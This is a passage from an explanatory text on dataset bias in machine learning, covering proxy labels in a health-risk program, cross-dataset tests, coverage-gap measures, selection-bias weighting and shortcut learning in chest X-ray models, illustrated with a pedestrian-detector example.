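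Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

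The program did not use race as an input. It was trained with each patient's total medical cost in the following year as the label, and it predicted that cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to obstacles such as poverty and transport, and to interactions between Black patients and the health system. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients, and training on more records would improve the cost prediction without correcting this.

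Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but that group's share of all active chronic conditions was 14.8% instead of 10.5%.

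The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, so it was not limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in this national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, inputs and training process but used a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

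The new label, a count of conditions, is still a proxy because it depends on diagnoses. Suresh and Guttag list "diagnosed with a condition" as a poor substitute for having it, because doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the count understates their illness too. The team partly guarded against this by comparing laboratory results and vital signs. These also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

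### Tests on image datasets

Researchers in image recognition had tried to measure bias in datasets some years before these frameworks. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), named four kinds:

- **Selection bias:** a dataset favours certain kinds of image, such as street scenes.
- **Capture bias:** photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways.
- **Category bias:** people define a category loosely, so one labeller writes "grass" and another "lawn".
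- **Negative-set bias:** the images without the object do not represent the rest of the world.

Selection bias is a form of representation bias, and category bias is a form of measurement bias. The negative set is not listed separately among the seven sources, but it matters for the car. If the detector's training negatives include no shop mannequins or statues, the car may brake for one. When Torralba and Efros kept the test images of the object for three of their datasets but drew the negatives from all six datasets instead of one, performance fell by about 20%.

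Their cross-dataset test measures how well a detector trained on one dataset works on another. They trained person detectors on six datasets, using 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each, and tested every detector on all six. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports them where there are none.

| Test images from | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset (mean of five) |
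|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| LabelMe | 66.6 | 37.5 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet | 59.6 | 38.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 100 | 57.9 |
| MSRC | 74.7 | 63.7 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 45.6 |

Scores are best compared within a row, because some test sets are easier than others. The detector trained on PASCAL averaged 59.8 on the other five datasets and only 56.3 on its own, mostly because PASCAL's test images are hard. But in every row, training on the same dataset beat the average of the alternatives. The test used small samples and methods that neural networks have since replaced, so the sizes of the drops are of historical interest. The procedure is still useful. For example, a car maker can test its detector on images that another company recorded in another city. A large drop would reveal a problem, but not which of the four biases caused it.

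Torralba and Efros also trained a program to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger collections from the internet, whose makers had aimed for variety. A modern network identified the source of an image among three datasets 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. With six datasets, it was right 69.2% of the time. When Liu and He divided a single dataset at random and trained the network to tell the parts apart, it found no general pattern. The networks were therefore detecting real differences between the collections.

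The result does not show how much those differences harm a model in use, since two datasets can be easy to tell apart and both work well for a task. Liu and He also distinguish this kind of bias from social bias. A collection of indoor furniture pictures may contain hardly any social bias but still be a very poor sample of the world. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers have since applied the naming game to driving datasets, licence plates and brain scans. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) adapts the cross-dataset test to racial categories in face datasets. It assumes that a strong classifier learns the rules a dataset's makers used to assign people to categories, so comparing classifiers also compares those rules.

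### NIST's three categories

In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on representative data and fair algorithms and overlook bias that comes from people and institutions. They divide bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices that favour some social groups over others, with or without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error caused by unrepresentative samples, wrong data or unsuitable models. Human bias is systematic error in how individuals and groups think.

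Historical bias counts as systemic, deployment bias as human, and representation, measurement and evaluation bias as statistical. The two schemes disagree about annotators, whose reporting errors NIST lists as human bias and Suresh and Guttag would include in measurement bias. For the detector's missing boxes, an engineer following NIST would examine how the annotators work, while one following Suresh and Guttag would examine what the labels record. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of a human bias does not bring it under control, so asking annotators to take more care at night would probably not be enough.

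NIST's categories are too broad to use for choosing a repair. A shortage of night images and a faulty proxy for health both count as statistical bias, although the first requires more records and the second requires a new label. The categories are more useful early on, when an organisation decides what problem to solve and whose data to use.

### Overlapping sources and missing evidence

One objection to the seven sources is that a single defect can belong to several. Suppose many streets have no dropped kerbs, so wheelchair users avoid them. An accurate recording of traffic would show few wheelchair users, which is representation bias with a historical cause. The defect in the health program also has a historical cause, because unequal access to care made cost a bad proxy. Suresh and Guttag accept that the categories overlap, but reply that treating each one as distinct makes bias less confusing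 and easier to tackle. The health case partly supports them, because the manufacturer could change its label without waiting for access to care to become equal.

Finding evidence is harder, because the dataset may not contain what an analyst needs to identify the source of a bias. With only the cost records, the health program would have appeared fair. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could link the program's scores to diagnoses and laboratory results, and they say that researchers without the training data, the objective and the prediction method can only guess at the mechanism. Identifying historical bias requires knowledge of how discrimination worked in the field, and identifying aggregation bias requires a reason to think that groups differ. Torralba and Efros add that measuring a dataset's bias means comparing it with the world, which requires a second dataset that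 may have biases of its own.

Knowing the application can narrow the search. Suresh and Guttag suggest looking for measurement bias where labels record human decisions, and for representation or evaluation bias where images come from the web. A trial repair can then test the suspicion, as changing the label did in the health study. The car maker could have a second team add the missing boxes to its existing night images, then retrain the detector and test it on separate night images with carefully checked labels. If the detector then misses fewer people in dark clothes, the labels were at least part of the cause. If it misses as many as before, the maker has reason to check next how many such people its crews recorded.

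## Coverage gaps

The maker of the pedestrian detector can check how many people in dark clothes its crews recorded at night only if someone thinks of that combination and the images include the information needed to count it. Methods for finding coverage gaps mostly help with the counting, which is easier than deciding what to count.

### Behaviour without examples

For *n* training examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the average error that training reduces is

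*L*(*M*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*M*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. If no example shows an unlit road, no term in the sum depends on what the model does there. Two detectors that give the same outputs on every training image have the same *L*, even if one finds every pedestrian on unlit roads and the other finds none. Which of them the developers end up with depends on the network's structure, the random numbers training starts from, and how closely unlit scenes resemble scenes in the data. The detector may work well on unlit roads, but nothing in the data forces it to.

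Testing on data from the same drives cannot distinguish the two detectors either. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified because it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but "behave very differently in deployment domains" (quoted in *Losing the name before the box*, 2026). The 2026 paper compares five runs that adapted one detector to a narrow task and differed only in their random starting point. Their accuracy on the task varied by no more than 1.54 points, and the most accurate run scored lowest on objects outside the task.

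### Hidden stratification

As with the face benchmarks, an overall score can hide failures on a small group even when the test set includes that group. If 2% of the pedestrians in the detector's test set are on unlit roads, the detector could miss half of them and 1% of the others, and its overall miss rate would be 1.98%, still within a 2% limit.

A class such as "lung cancer" contains distinct, unlabelled subsets, and a model may do badly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network for detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors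 insert to treat the condition.

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already under treatment, although untreated cases are the dangerous ones. The same team found a smaller effect in a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

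Newer studies also find that sparse subsets are common. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) paired each class in three image datasets with each visual concept and measured how well the training data covered each pair. Coverage was below 0.05 for 26.9% of pairs in the face dataset, 33.9% in the skin lesion dataset and 67.2% in the bird dataset. Low coverage was associated with weaker internal representations of the concept. Resampling to balance the classes left the ranking by coverage largely unchanged, so a balanced dataset can have the same gaps as an unbalanced one.

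### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, makes the search for such spots systematic. The analyst lists the dimensions of the ODD as factors, divides each factor into a few values, tags every image and counts which combinations occur. Published ODD taxonomies offer a starting list. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), for instance, describes driving scenes with part of the taxonomy in ISO 34503 and adds concepts of its own. The pedestrian detector might have these six factors, with the same numbers of values as in a traffic-sign case:

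| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day; dusk or dawn; night with street lighting; night without |
| Place | Main street; side street; junction; country road |
| Distance | Under 20 m; 20–40 m; 40–60 m; over 60 m |
| Weather | Dry; light rain; heavy rain |
| Movement | Standing; walking; running |
| Clothing | Light; mixed; dark |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways to choose one value from every factor. Few teams could collect enough images of each. Pairs of values are more manageable:

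- Three pairs of factors have four values each: 3 × 16 = 48.
- Nine pairs combine a four-valued with a three-valued factor: 9 × 12 = 108.
- Three pairs of factors have three values each: 3 × 9 = 27.

That makes 183 pairs of values. The general measure is *t*-way coverage, the share of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a dataset *D*:

*CC*ᵗ(*D*) = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

*D*ᵗ is the set of combinations present in the dataset, and *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid combinations. If the crews record only by day, the dataset lacks three values of light. Each of these pairs with 17 values of the other factors, so the dataset lacks 3 × 17 = 51 pairs, and its 2-way coverage is at most 132/183, or 72%. Missing pairs can matter even when coverage is high. A dataset that lacks only the pair of dark clothing and unlit roads has a coverage of 182/183, or 99.5%, but that pair occurs in 144 of the 1,728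 full combinations.

The case for small values of *t* comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft NIST white paper (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), cites studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Learned models may not follow the same pattern. *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides by Kuhn, describes one driving failure with two factors (a white truck and a bright sky) and another with at least three (the angle of the car, rain and the direction of the sun). Full 2-way coverage could miss the second failure. The work grows quickly with *t*, and the detector has 847 combinations of three values.

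The measure also does not account for the number of images. Each image contains 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover all 183, but nobody could train a reliable detector on so few. The measure does not account for how often each pair occurs in traffic either. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes the completeness of aviation data, which is whether they span the combinations in the ODD, from their representativeness, which is whether they follow its distribution. Combinatorial coverage measures only completeness.

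### Comparing training data with the domain of use

Even with a list of factors, the analyst may not know which combinations the cars will actually meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), a group from Virginia Tech and NIST, proposed comparing two datasets directly. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC), is the share of combinations in a target dataset *T* that are absent from a source dataset *S*:

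*SDCC*ᵗ(*T*, *S*) = |*T*ᵗ \ *S*ᵗ| / |*T*ᵗ|

An SDCC of 0 means that the source contains every combination in the target, and 1 means that it contains none of them. If cars on the road log 170 pairs of values and the training set lacks 34 of those, the SDCC is 34/170 = 0.2.

NIST's main example concerns aircraft in two sets of satellite images, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. Kuhn's slides offer an explanation based on 12 image features, each divided into three ranges. The larger set lacked 12% of the pairs of ranges found in the smaller set, while the smaller set lacked only 2% of those in the larger. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary from SoS-VO, members of the same group say that SDCC could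 have predicted the result. That is plausible, but the example is a single pair of datasets with an explanation that fits the result.

SDCC also cannot find a combination that is missing from both datasets. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a small vehicle simulation with snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. The analyst has to decide whether such a combination could occur in use.

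### Searching for uncovered patterns

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, set a minimum number of records, τ, for each combination and search for combinations with fewer. They write combinations as patterns, in which X means "any value". For the detector, the pattern "unlit night, X, X, X, X, dark clothing" matches every image of a person in dark clothing on an unlit road at night. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than τ records match it. They suggest a τ of around 30, a statistical rule of thumb.

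With X counted as an extra value for each factor, the six factors give 5³ × 4³ = 8,000 patterns. The search can skip many of them because a specific pattern can never match more records than a more general pattern that contains it. If the dark-clothing pattern is uncovered because only 12 images match it, the 399 more specific patterns below it are uncovered too. The algorithm reports only the maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns for which every pattern one step more general is covered, so the analyst sees one line instead of 400.

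The number of maximal patterns can still grow exponentially with the number of factors, so no algorithm can list them quickly in every case. Choosing the fewest new records that would close the gaps is also computationally hard. The team uses a greedy method that repeatedly picks the record type that fills the most remaining gaps. A human expert first has to remove impossible combinations.

Asudeh and colleagues tried the search on 6,889 records from the COMPAS data on reoffending. With a threshold of 10 records, every value of sex, age, race and marital status had enough records on its own, but the search returned 65 maximal uncovered patterns. One pattern, widowed Hispanic people, had two records, both of people who had offended several times.

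### Does coverage predict error?

In the same study, Asudeh and colleagues trained a classifier on data that included no Hispanic women, then tested it on 20 Hispanic women. Its accuracy was below 50% for these women and 76% overall. Adding up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data raised accuracy for this group and left overall accuracy at 76%. With only 20 women in the test group, each one changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points. Accuracy was 39% and 59% for two other groups, each left out in turn, so the size of the harm depends on more than whether a group is missing. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each group resembled the remaining records.

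In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits, then rotated 10,000 images by each of six angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its ink density, and the image's region in a map that a second network had learned from upright digits. An image counted as "covered" if each of the six pairs of its factor values appeared somewhere in the training data.

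| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 28% | 9% |

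At every angle the network did worse on images with a pair absent from training. Cody and colleagues treat this as a rebuttal of earlier critics, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. The table supports only the narrower claim that images with unseen pairs are harder at a given angle, because accuracy on covered images also fell to 21%. NIST had explained the aircraft result by the share of target pairs absent from training, but here that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell sharply. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the target, rose steadily.

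The choice of factors mattered even more. When the team left out the learned map, the correlation disappeared, because loops and ink density hardly change when a digit is rotated. Similarly, a car maker that tagged only place, movement and clothing could find full coverage in a dataset with no night images. A follow-up, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), aims to strengthen the link between coverage and classification error by improving the learned features.

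In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) used a similar count to extend test sets for stop signs and railway tracks. Performance fell on the extended sets, which they interpret as a sign that the new images exposed weaknesses. But their procedure also filters new images by whether they lower performance, so the filter may explain some of the drop. They add that a coverage tool can suggest implausible scenes, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which someone has to remove.

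### What an absence can establish

If a dataset contains no wheelchair users, the analyst can still put an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose they make up a share *p* of the pedestrians in the ODD, and the dataset contains *n* pedestrians drawn independently. The probability that the dataset contains no wheelchair users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The analyst can therefore rule out any share above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one.

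For 10,000 independent pedestrians, the limit on the share of wheelchair users is 0.03%. A fleet that meets ten million pedestrians a year could still meet 3,000 wheelchair users. At that rate, the crews would need to observe about 100,000 independent pedestrians on average to collect 30 examples, so teams look for rare cases on purpose.

The bound assumes that samples are independent, but neighbouring video frames show the same people. 10,000 frames from 100 short drives may therefore carry little more information than 100 independent samples, which would raise the bound to about 3%. The bound also applies only to the population that the crews sampled. No number of recordings made during office hours can limit the share of anything that happens at night. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that makers of image datasets usually choose the classes and the number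 of images for each, then collect images to fill them. This is far from random sampling, and a larger dataset does not correct it.

### Completeness checks with ontologies

A list of factors treats every value as a separate label. An ontology formally describes the things in a domain and the relations between them, so it can also state that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian, sits lower than a standing adult and may have a companion behind the chair. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for a simple tree of categories, and that nobody can enumerate every driving situation.

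Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, apply the idea to images of emergency vehicles. They build a domain ontology from KBpedia, which combines seven public knowledge bases, and use a second ontology for aspects of image quality such as blur and low contrast. They compare the dataset with both ontologies and flag whatever is missing or under-represented. They consider a dataset complete only if its proportions are also correct, so the check could also flag a dataset whose makers had deliberately added extra night images.

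*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares the operational design domain (ODD) that the designers defined with the one their sensors recorded, and uses the missing entities to decide what to record next. Some elements are hard to extract from existing recordings, and tags from outside services may be less accurate.

### Dimensions nobody listed

All these counts measure coverage only along dimensions that somebody listed. The detector's six factors do not include age, so a dataset with no children could cover 100% of the 183 pairs and of the 1,728 full combinations. An ontology makes an omission less likely, but Vonderhaar and colleagues concede that the boundaries of a domain can be subjective and that missing entities can introduce bias.

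*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage metrics from de Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the recorded scenarios cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving the scenario catalogue covers. If many recordings fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete.

In slice discovery, a program searches for groups of records where the model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple form of it, grouping test images by the network's internal features and comparing error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, which would have given an analyst a good clue that errors were more common in images without drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the known subsets well.

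A discovered group may also have no obvious meaning, which makes it hard to decide what new data to record. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) avoids this problem by searching only along dimensions from the ODD, and it also corrects for noisy tags. The results are easier for safety engineers to use, but the search again depends on a list that someone chose. Both kinds of search need examples, so neither can find errors on wheelchair users if no test image shows one.

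Expert lists can help identify conditions that are absent from all the data. CV-HAZOP, for example, is a catalogue of visual hazards that analysts can go through without any images. Such a list may also be incomplete, but it does not inherit the omissions of a particular dataset. It is probably best to start with expert lists, then count combinations, and then use slice discovery on the test results to look for dimensions the experts missed.

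### Synthetic images as a remedy

Once the maker knows what is missing, it can record more images or generate them. Abbaspour and colleagues see synthetic data as a way to produce rare or dangerous scenes at scale and at lower cost. One of their examples, Adver-City, uses a driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, with intense glare and heavy fog. They also describe generative world models, which by 2026 could produce detailed scenes that change over time. *Chameleon* (2024) uses generative models to add images for the uncovered groups that the pattern search finds.

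The advantage of generated images is clearest for scenes that no crew could responsibly stage, such as a child running in front of a car at night. But a coverage count includes generated images whether or not they are realistic. A thousand renderings of dark-clothed figures would fill the detector's gap by that count, even if the simulator drew shadows and camera noise wrongly. Real images can have a similar problem. *Towards Safer Cities* warns that models trained on passenger-car datasets may transfer less well when the viewpoint differs.

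A simple precaution is to add "real or synthetic" as a seventh factor. This raises the number of pairs from 183 to 225, and the pair "unlit night, real" stays visibly empty until somebody records such images. The maker can then train one detector with the synthetic night images and one without, and compare them on real pedestrians on unlit roads. That test requires some real night drives, even if the maker generates all its night images for training.

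## Sampling and selection bias

A dataset can include every condition in the ODD but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the crews who collect the detector's images during office hours add a few winter evenings to their schedule. The dataset now has night images, but in a far smaller proportion than the cars will encounter on the road. Statisticians study such distortions by modeling how each record gets into the data.

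### A model of inclusion

Treat every situation the cars will meet as a record with an input *x* (the image) and a correct label *y*. A variable *s* equals 1 if the record enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of records inside the dataset is

*p*(*x*, *y* | *s* = 1) = *p*(*x*, *y*) · *p*(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*s* = 1)

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the record's frequency in use. The rest of the right-hand side is the record's chance of inclusion divided by the average chance. If all records have the same chance, the ratio is 1 and the dataset is a fair sample.

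Suppose night makes up 30% of driving but 5% of the data, and pedestrians are equally common by day and by night. The ratio is then 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, for night records and 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, for day records. A day record was about eight times as likely to enter the dataset as a night record. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% by night, its overall miss rate depends on the mix:

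- **In the dataset:** 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%
- **In use:** 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 12% = 5.0%

The test result of 2.5% is half the true figure, although every image and label is correct. Collecting a hundred times as many images on the same schedule would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

### Importance weights

An analyst can undo the distortion by giving each record an importance weight that cancels the ratio:

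*w*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*s* = 1) / *p*(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*)

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove that this works on average. Let ℓ(*x*, *y*) be any measure of error, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. The expected weighted error in the dataset is

Σ *p*(*x*, *y* | *s* = 1) · *w*(*x*, *y*) · ℓ(*x*, *y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · ℓ(*x*, *y*)

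because the chances of inclusion cancel. The right-hand side is the expected error in use. In the example, the weight is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for night records and 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, for day records. The weighted test result is 0.95 × 0.74 × 2% + 0.05 × 6 × 12%, which gives the correct 5.0%. Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each record's term in the loss.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A test set of 2,000 pedestrians would contain only 100 at night, and the weighted miss rate depends mostly on those 100. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.5 for a test set of the same size in which 30% of the pedestrians appear at night. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, criticise the usual training weights because they do not account for this kind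 of added variance. Their method adjusts the weights and the model together, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

The analyst usually has to estimate the chances of inclusion, so the weights will contain errors too. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for one older family of methods (kernel methods with a penalty on complex solutions), inexact weights change the model's error by at most a constant times the distance between the estimated and exact weights. The constant gets smaller as the penalty gets stronger.

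### What the analyst has to know

The information needed to calculate the weights depends on what influenced inclusion.

Under the office-hours schedule, inclusion depends only on the input. The chance that a crew records a scene depends on the hour, but at any given hour it is the same whether or not a pedestrian is present. The dataset then has the wrong mix of inputs, but the relation between an input and its label, *p*(*y* | *x*), is the same as in use. To correct the mix, the analyst needs only unlabelled records from the population of use, such as driving logs that give the time of day. For inputs with a limited number of values, Cortes and colleagues estimate the chance of inclusion by dividing the number of times a value appears in the labelled dataset by the number of times it appears in the full collection. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) extends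 the weights to cases where inclusion also depends on a recorded protected attribute, such as race.

Whether an example is included can also depend on its label. Suppose the maker trains a component to decide whether a small patch of an image shows a pedestrian. To save storage, the maker keeps every patch that does and one in ten of those that do not. This makes the odds of a pedestrian ten times too high for every kind of patch, so a true probability of 1 in 11 becomes 1 in 2 in the training data. According to *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction* (2020), having too few examples of some inputs mostly makes a model less certain, whereas having too few examples of one label puts its decision boundary in the wrong place. The analyst can correct this using the true proportion of each label where the model will be used, which might come from a small, labelled random sample. The paper recommends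 changing the likelihood function used in training rather than weighting the records.

Selection bias is hardest to handle when inclusion depends on both the input and the label. For example, annotators might discard night images when they cannot tell whether a dark shape is a person. The remaining night images would then show mostly pedestrians who are easy to recognize, and neither driving logs nor the overall proportion of pedestrians would reveal this. The analyst needs the probability of inclusion for each combination of input and label. To estimate it, the analyst can keep the discarded images and label a random sample of them using a better sensor, or assume a mathematical form for the selection, as statisticians have done since the 1970s. With the second method, the result depends on the assumed form.

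| Inclusion depends on | What the dataset gets wrong | Weight | Outside information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | The mix of inputs | *p*(*s* = 1) / *p*(*s* = 1 \| *x*) | Unlabelled records from use |
| Label only | The proportions of the labels, and so *p*(*y* \| *x*) | *p*(*s* = 1) / *p*(*s* = 1 \| *y*) | The proportion of each label in use |
| Both | Potentially all of these | *p*(*s* = 1) / *p*(*s* = 1 \| *x*, *y*) | Labels for some excluded records, or an assumed selection rule |

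*A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) addresses the last case by adding unlabelled records from the population on which the model will be used to the training set. It draws on an earlier result that the error in estimating a record's chance of inclusion depends on how often the rarest kind of record occurs. The estimates are therefore likely to be worst for the conditions that most need correcting.

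### Records with no chance of inclusion

All these corrections require every kind of record that occurs in use to have some chance of inclusion. If the probability of inclusion, *p*(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y*), is zero for some kind of record, its weight is undefined and the sample contains no such records to weight. The weighted sum then omits that part of the population, and the selection bias becomes a coverage gap.

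Suppose half of the night driving takes place on unlit roads, and the crews never film there. The detector misses 12% of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 30% on unlit roads. The true miss rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.15 × 30% = 7.7%. An analyst who knows only that night is under-represented will still use a weight of 6 and get 5.0%, because this weighting applies the miss rate on lit streets to all night driving. The calculation does not reveal the error, so the analyst has to compare the dataset with the ODD in more detail than day and night to notice it.

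### Shortcuts in chest X-ray data

Selection can also change what a model learns. If a dataset's makers take most positive examples from one source and most negatives from another, any visible trace of the source helps predict the label. A model can use that trace as a shortcut and still score well on test images selected in the same way.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The team trained a network on pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients in the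 pooled test set by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network could easily have learned that rule. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

The three hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled X-rays, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment with controlled selection. They drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

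| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced cohort scored lowest on the hospitals that supplied the training data and highest in Indiana. A developer who tested only on the pooled data would have chosen the network with the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the gap between internal and external results was statistically significant for all four unbalanced cohorts.

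Taking all the data from a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negatives from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positives from an online collection of published figures and other web images, and 112,120 negatives from the NIH. Positive X-rays from the NIH and negative ones from the online collection had no chance of inclusion, so no weighting could separate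 the disease from the source. Networks trained on this dataset lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images to find out what the networks were using. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models and stricter labels did not remove the loss of performance. A second training set, with positives and negatives from the same Spanish region, had the same problem. They warn that even an external test can miss a shortcut that works in both the training and test data. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, and sex may be related to who tests positive.

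Later evidence suggests that careful collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each test for one kind of shortcut and flag it if they can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

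The pedestrian detector could learn a shortcut in the same way. If the maker films people at night with a new camera but takes footage of empty night roads from an older archive, the detector might associate the new camera's noise pattern with pedestrians. A table of camera against label would reveal the problem before training, and the maker could then film empty roads with the new camera as well.

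### Selective labels

The selective labels problem occurs when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank has input data for every loan applicant, but it has repayment labels only for those it approved. Similarly, a hospital has biopsy results only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy.

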